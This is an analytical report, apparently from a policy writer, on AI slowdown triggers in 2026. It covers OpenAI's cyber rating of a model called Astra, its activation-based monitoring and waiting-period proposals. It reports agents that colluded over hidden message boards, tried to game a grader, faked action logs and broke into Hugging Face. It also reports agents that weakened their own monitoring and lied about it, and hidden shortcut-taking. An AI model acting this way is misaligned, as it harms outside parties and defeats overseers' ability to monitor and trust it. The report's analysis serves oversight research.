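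OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Other pauses overlapped with this one, and some had started earlier. Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

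| What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | How long | What let work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | A limited route for running code returned "fairly quickly"; the rest varied | A check of each workload, with changes to some |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks | Better isolation, wider monitoring, stronger alignment training |
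| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | The incident and the Astra finding together | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| Astra work that did not meet the new controls | The Astra finding | From 7 August; a significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August | Moving each workload to a compliant environment |
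| Some smaller experimental training runs | None specific | Still on hold on 1 September | Not stated |

Only part of this slowdown can be clearly attributed to the Critical finding. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, presented the whole slowdown as a response to both the incident and the finding, but two weeks later OpenAI tied the two-week pause to the incident alone. Only the pause on non-compliant Astra work clearly followed from the framework, and OpenAI's posts do not say how many workloads it covered or how much computing power they would have used. The run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for later versions, so holding it back did not delay the model released in September. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's own development and release, but does not say by how much.

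### The new monitoring

OpenAI had previously monitored the training and internal use that it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. The model that broke into Hugging Face ran unmonitored. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

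Under the new system, small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which makes this a small-scale slowdown trigger.

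The monitoring system now covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI extended it on 7 August to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run a model) that it monitors. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, which is a little too high. Monitoring uses 20 units of compute for every 100 it monitors, or a sixth of the combined total, and the share is smaller still once unmonitored computing is included. That is still a lot of compute for supervision. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, but gives no figure.

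### The evidence for the rating

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical cyber rating. Its evidence includes tests in which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results in the lower two rows of this table come from Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in as an outside evaluator.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
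| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to what OpenAI uses in its internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios (average success) | 59% | 27% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered two previously unknown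 flaws.

The most direct evidence comes from two long trials on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. Astra compromised a browser in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to attack the public version, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. In the other trial, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and has not named the products.

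Irregular's results are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on FrontierCyber rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to the system card, although Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

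It is debatable whether Astra met the definition. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" hardened systems, and the outside evaluator did not see the model defeat the best-protected targets. OpenAI could have cited either point to keep the rating at High, but it chose the stricter reading. That was sensible because, as OpenAI acknowledges, its evaluations give only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, though another company might have decided differently.

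### What counted as enough to release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Two days before the release, the company had declined to give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the decision. Both relied on an internal safeguards report, and the public has seen a summary of it.

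The framework allows release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's worst cases include disrupted infrastructure and break-ins at financial institutions costing billions of dollars. OpenAI cited several kinds of evidence that the safeguards were good enough.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried eight times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). In practice, attempts are not independent, and classifiers can block what the model fails to refuse. Four outside firms tested the model with these additional safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

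OpenAI planted decoy targets around some very hard cyber tasks to test whether a model that couldn't solve its task would attack the surrounding infrastructure without authorisation instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, did so in more than half of the tests, and Astra did so in none.

OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's strongest cyber abilities. It gave access first to a small group of testers, then to vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Security staff often write a harmless demonstration exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks of this kind with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users also face false alarms, which can interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

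OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model can underperform undetected when testers tell it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined the same problem before release but had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. On 9 September OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

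On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through the software it depends on. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both findings can be correct because they come from different tests, but the decision to release Astra relied on OpenAI's finding.

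### The UK institute's simulated network

Three months after the release, AISI published results relevant to the capability rating, the other half of the decision. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest simulated company network AISI has built. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI staff assessed likely threats, reviewed the security design and, unusually for such a test, left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find its own route.

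GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

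*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". As recently as April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. In response to the new results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

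These results support OpenAI's rating better than most of its own published evidence does. Part of the Critical definition covers attacking a hardened target from start to finish with only a general goal, which is close to what AISI tested. But the conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test measured the models' capabilities, so it cannot show whether the safeguards on the public version work.

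If OpenAI's internal monitoring detects a five-hour attack early, an alert within 30 minutes and a decision within another 30 would come in time to interrupt it. That margin will shrink as models get faster.

### Whether the trigger worked

The case that the rule worked is that it changed OpenAI's behavior years after the company wrote it. Within a day of the finding, OpenAI had paused non-compliant work on its most advanced model and begun monitoring every use of that model with tools. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading lab has slowed down over what its own AI can do. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution".

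Some of the changes would probably have happened without any framework. OpenAI was already rebuilding its research security after the Hugging Face incident and might have locked down its next model regardless. But the restrictions specific to Astra are hard to explain by the incident alone, since Astra had no part in it. OpenAI also acted nearly four months before AISI published its results. A trigger that required published confirmation from a public body would have come long after the release.

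OpenAI still noticed late. Until 7 August, it ran Astra in at least some environments that it then judged inadequate for the model. Constantin counts at least three escapes by OpenAI's evaluation agents in the preceding three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. Karnofsky's proposed buffer is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI's "cannot rule out" finding provided little buffer, since the full rating followed 25 days later.

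Critics can also point out that OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. This did little harm to the rating, because OpenAI rated the model more severely than Irregular's results required. The decision to release is more worrying, because OpenAI's revenue depended on it and most of the published evidence that the safeguards were sufficient came from OpenAI. Accounts also differ about the people involved. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

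The complaint about rewriting the framework is partly justified. On 18 August, with Astra's status still unsettled, OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the document to cover training and deployment together. The company did not lower the threshold to accommodate Astra, though the timing looks bad. Its definition of Critical was the same on 7 August, on 1 September and in the system card. During those weeks it was still working out which safeguards a Critical model needs. By 18 November, it had set out its approach by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Because its framework requires safeguards for Critical models, OpenAI should have had more of this ready before such a model existed.

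Four weeks is quick, but an if-then commitment has no minimum wait, and the time may have been enough if most of the safeguards already existed. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was, because OpenAI never said what result would have prevented Astra's release. It published a refusal rate of 91.5% without saying whether 85% would have been acceptable. It also restarted its largest training run once new requirements were in place, but did not publish those requirements in full. OpenAI could have announced on 7 August which results Astra needed before release, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then have checked the September decision against those criteria.

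## The Hugging Face incident: misbehaviour as a reason to slow down

OpenAI rated Astra based on its capabilities. A few weeks earlier, the behaviour of other OpenAI models had given the company a different reason to slow down. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, the models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had asked them to do. This was a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend.

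### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, a model must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. On 7 July OpenAI approved a new round and began launching tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through a task step by step, many of them for days. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

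Many of the agents had no chance of succeeding. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

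Within a day, agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages in an internal service for installing software. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have earned them a perfect score. But some had read the benchmark's paper online and believed a grader would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. The agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

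The agents divided up the work. Some tried to swap their targets for easier ones, and others tried to falsify the records of their own actions. A number of agents gave up their own chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the rest. The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other attempts at the test, with clues about the grader. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

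Many of the agents recognised that this was out of bounds. One agent paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found that more than 90% of the agents already active on the board quickly joined in. A few refused on ethical grounds, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

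The two accounts differ slightly on motive. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, because many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

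### How the companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, still without knowing who was responsible. It said then that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some of them.

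| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | Axios reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of this kind |
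| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the software service | Paused some tests, closed a known security hole and rebuilt the service |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents the next day |

The July outage led to a small slowdown. OpenAI paused some tests and approved the restart on 7 July, after it had dealt with the security problem but before it understood what the agents' behaviour implied. By the next day the agents were messaging each other again by a different method. Between 13 and 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own networks and gained full control of a research cluster.

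The harm was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the benchmark, one database, internal credentials and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. The agents also got into an account at another service and an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

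### Amodei's argument, premise by premise

Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but writes that a swarm with similar misalignment and greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. In 6 to 12 months, he argues, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Franzen (2026) reported the argument in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* on 12 September, the day Amodei published it. The period he describes begins in March 2027, so events have not yet tested the claim, but its premises can be tested separately.

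*The behaviour came from the models as well as the test.* OpenAI had left off many of its usual protections, and the agents most involved had very large computing budgets. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could cut the rate more than 100-fold. This is good evidence that the July incident was not typical, but it is less reassuring when many agents are running. If a hundredth as many agents had joined the message board, there would still have been 12, and it took only one to set it up. OpenAI also found that unauthorised messaging and probing of its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, so the tendency existed before the test.

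Amodei's description of the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" is too strong. The agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent dropped a planned experiment because it might have lost its own score by running it. METR had to delegate most of its reading to AI agents, and it warns that these readers may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the swarm was.

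*Stronger models will be similarly misaligned.* The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI's decoy tests and the UK institute's simulations gave opposite results on whether Astra behaves better than earlier models. Amodei also mentions less severe incidents at Anthropic, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens across all the major developers. It seems safe to expect some misalignment in the next generation, though perhaps less than in July.

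*Capabilities will grow fast enough.* They are growing fast, as Astra's success on the UK institute's hardest simulated network showed. AI is also speeding up AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since January 2025, although more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help. But a single company network with nobody defending it is a far easier target than the entire internet. Amodei openly presents the figure of 6 to 12 months as a worry, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

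The incident is mixed evidence on whether anyone would stop a swarm of agents in time. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first ran code on its servers. The agents were also running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. A botnet spread over other people's machines could not be stopped that way. OpenAI took until 19 July to notice, but it says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. How much such monitoring helps depends on whether every other developer monitors its agents as closely.

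The argument is sound as a warning about what could happen, but much weaker as a forecast of when it will. It also justifies slowing down now without identifying which future incident should trigger the next slowdown. Amodei's November principles for legislation go further on that point.

### Pachocki's argument from monitoring

OpenAI's chief scientist had reached a similar conclusion six days before Amodei, and his argument did not depend on a botnet appearing by any particular date. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

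The reasoning starts with weaknesses in how developers teach models to behave. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but a model may not behave well in situations that training did not cover. The July agents, for example, followed a rule against manipulating humans but still broke into computers. Developers can also try to bring out the good behaviour a model learned from its original training text, but later training on very hard goals can undo this by teaching the model to bend its principles to fit the goal.

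Nobody has a satisfactory theory of which lessons will carry over, so developers depend on watching their models. OpenAI relies mainly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that the chain of thought is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

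This is harder to dismiss than Amodei's scenario, because it requires only that capabilities grow faster than developers' ability to check them. Pachocki raises the serious objection that the world may need stronger AI quickly to defend itself against other people's AI. The trigger is also vague, since "much longer" is not a threshold. Pachocki wants company scaling policies to become widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Meanwhile, OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki considers the only way to stay at the frontier.

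### Which evidence could set off a slowdown

A trigger based on real incidents would be easy to explain. For instance, a developer might have to stop work whenever its agents break into another organisation. But someone has to discover and report the incident first, which can take months.

OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19, most of them from May or June. It rated two of the latest four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in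 June and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. A trigger based on published incidents would have stopped work in the autumn because of what agents did before the summer, and OpenAI had released Astra in between.

Counting incidents also penalises the companies that report them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have published more, but the count makes its models look seven times worse. OpenAI had not separately disclosed an earlier incident involving a wiki, because it considered the case similar to others it had described. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Without one, a developer can stay under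 an incident threshold by choosing what to count as an incident.

Even a well-documented incident can be hard to interpret. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both cases arose in internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe cases, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI suggested a "benign" explanation, over-persistence, in which an agent intent on finishing a task removes whatever is in its way without wanting to escape oversight. But it also said it had no satisfying explanation, and Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*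 that the cause is unknown.

Over-persistence fits the July incident fairly well, since those agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. It fits the false denial less well, unless the agent had lost track of its own actions or thought that admitting them would endanger the task. Researchers could test this explanation by giving agents work that the monitoring does not obstruct, since a merely over-persistent agent should then leave the monitoring alone.

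The agent's goal matters for choosing a remedy. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task is broken, which should help with persistence but might do little about an agent whose goal is to avoid oversight. The goal matters less for deciding whether to slow down, because once an agent has weakened monitoring, the next problem is harder to catch either way.

Tests built to tempt a model into misbehaving avoid the delay, because a developer can run them before release. Developers can also repeat them and use them to compare models. OpenAI's decoy targets were one such test. Google reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in similar tests, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. But results depend heavily on the set-up, as the 100-fold difference at OpenAI shows. A rule based on these tests would have to specify the instructions,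 the computing budget and the number of agents in advance. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed the message board. Models may also behave well because they suspect a test. The July agents thought a great deal about how OpenAI would grade them, even if they guessed wrong.

A developer's failure to show that its model is safe could also be the trigger. Work would stop unless the developer could make a convincing argument for continuing, called a safety case. This trigger wouldn't require an agent to break into a system first, and poor monitoring would count against the developer instead of helping it. OpenAI did something similar on 26 August, when it said that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run two days later. Outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was almost complete by then or the standard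 was low.

Safety cases are hard to judge without a theory of how models generalise, so a strict judge might never accept one and a lenient judge might accept them all. They seem better suited to ending a pause than to starting one. An incident can justify stopping work the same day, and a safety case that someone outside the company has examined can then be used to decide when to resume.

### When the count falls but the problem remains

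Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026) reports a result that is a problem for any trigger that counts observed misbehaviour. In one training run, Google accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which looks like a large improvement, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

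Pachocki's essay explains why this can happen. If developers reward only the result, a model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning. Once they penalise the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training may reinforce either. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI tries to follow the same rule.

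Suppose a rule halts training whenever monitors find more than 50 openly discussed shortcuts per 1,000 tasks. If a model's count falls 61%, from 100 to 39, the developer may resume training, although nobody has shown that the model takes fewer shortcuts. Google made its mistake by accident and published the result. A developer with an expensive training run on hold would be under pressure to keep adjusting the model until the alarms stopped, and could produce the same effect without meaning to deceive anyone.

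A trigger of this kind therefore needs a rule about training as well as a numerical threshold. The developer would have to disclose whether it had penalised anything in training that the monitors read, and counts from before and after such a penalty would not be comparable.

Counting what agents do, rather than what they write about it, would also help, but records of actions can be unreliable too. METR found faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from July. The fakes it found were small and obvious experiments, and it could not rule out that it had missed better ones. It had also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the evidence, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. Developers would need to keep logs where agents cannot reach them and have people check at least a sample by hand.

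A rise in visible misbehaviour is still a good reason to stop, since a model has little to gain from inventing it. To restart, the developer should have to show both a fall in visible misbehaviour and an improvement on tests that do not depend on the model's own account, such as planted decoys whose logs the agents cannot alter.

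## AI that builds AI: waiting periods, compute limits and risk ceilings

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems, could leave too little time to test a model or investigate an incident before the next model arrives. In 2026 several people proposed slowing it for that reason, whether or not any single model had crossed a threshold.

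Suppose evaluators need three months to examine a model properly. If developers finish a new model once a year, the evaluators' results describe the newest model for nine months out of twelve. If they finish one every two months, the results are always out of date, however good the tests are.

### Anthropic's evidence from its own staff

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines without regard to quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from AI, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat high.

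Claude is much better at carrying out research than at directing it. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the first Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

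Anthropic concludes that AI cannot yet build its own successor. But it argues that there is reason for concern even if AI lacks good judgement, because most progress in the field comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up a job. If AI does 80% of a job ten times faster and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already reached this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

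But review is also a form of oversight. A company that wants the rest of the speed-up has to review less or let AI do the reviewing, and Anthropic already has Claude read every proposed change. Competition therefore pushes companies to weaken the step where a person might catch a mistake. In Anthropic's worst case, the occasional misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors, until people lose control. Anthropic also describes a better outcome, in which well-aligned models solve the problem themselves. It does not know which to expect, and it concedes that people may fail to build the tools they need to find out in time.

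### Asking for brakes without saying when to use them

Anthropic said in the same report that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It wrote that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but proposed none of these. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic kept releasing stronger models into November, which fits that reading, although its rivals never met its condition.

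On 28 July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter has no signal, threshold or release condition.

The employees asked for tools to verify a halt and left the decision to halt for later, whereas the March 2023 letter demanded an immediate halt and left verification to others. People who disagree about when to slow down can all sign a letter like the employees', which probably helped it attract so many names. Asking early is sensible because verification tools take time to build. But a government could fully satisfy the employees' request by funding research on those tools for years, without slowing anybody down.

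The AI Futures Project, the research group to which Lifland belongs, responded about a week later with specific rules. It thinks the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation, and that preparation would mainly make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. If so, the missing tools are a better reason to delay an international agreement, in which governments have to check on each other, than to delay a domestic rule.

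### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that would give government the power to stop a training run. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) and its second part, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describe five principles for companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
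| Risk assessment | Developers assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks; government can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with access close to an employee's check that safety practices work |
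| A speed limit on self-improvement | Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency blocks models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security |

Parekh notes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a run without showing that disaster was imminent. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on capability research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a compute limit only slows it down. The word "matching" is a difficulty because somebody has to decide how much extra safety a given gain in capability calls for. OpenAI's decision to release Astra shows how much judgement that involves.

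The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Amodei treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. He does not object to AI companies using models to write code that filters data or to speed up calculations on their chips, as they have for years. He thinks no company should allow the other extreme, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. The speed limit would separate the two cases by the age of the model, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Representative Greg Casar wants Congress to ban recursive self-improvement.

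A waiting period that ends on a fixed date has the weakness that Finke found in fixed time limits on treaties. Its effectiveness would therefore depend heavily on how willing the agency was to extend it when the tests went badly.

OpenAI published an essay hours after Amodei's. Parekh reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards are shown to work. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But they proposed no waiting period and gave government no role in enforcing the limits.

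### Fourteen days

Anthropic is trying its own shorter wait, keeping each new frontier model out of research on more capable successors for 14 days. Safety and security teams can use the new model immediately. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The same day, Anthropic separately announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. This moves the start for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the training delay, and that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal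 systems. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, beyond the dozens who had already moved.

Häggström calculates that the 14-day rule would add a total delay of 84 days (6 × 14), less than three months, if Anthropic trains six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its own AI and nobody makes any progress during the waits. He considers even these assumptions optimistic.

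The second assumption does look too generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a simulation based on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In it, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants in law delays superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of a year, whereas in September he had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

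Such figures depend heavily on the model used to produce them, but the mechanism is plausible. If each AI model is a small improvement on the last, a developer loses little by setting the newest one aside. The wait would set the developer back more after a sudden jump in capability, which is also when people would most want the time.

Amodei argues that even a short wait of 14 days prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and he says Anthropic may lengthen it. He calls the wait "a first small step". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the six-week training delay "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

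That is a better defence of the six weeks than of the 14 days. A company with a three-month lead gives up half of it in six weeks. It gives up far less in two weeks, particularly if it would have spent part of that time testing the model anyway, and two weeks is too short for much of an investigation. OpenAI took 12 days after approving its agents' July hacking test to notice what they were doing, and 25 days to settle Astra's cyber rating. Anthropic also decides for itself where safety research ends and capability research begins. AI Futures expects even a regulator to find that line very difficult to draw, because most research mixes the two.

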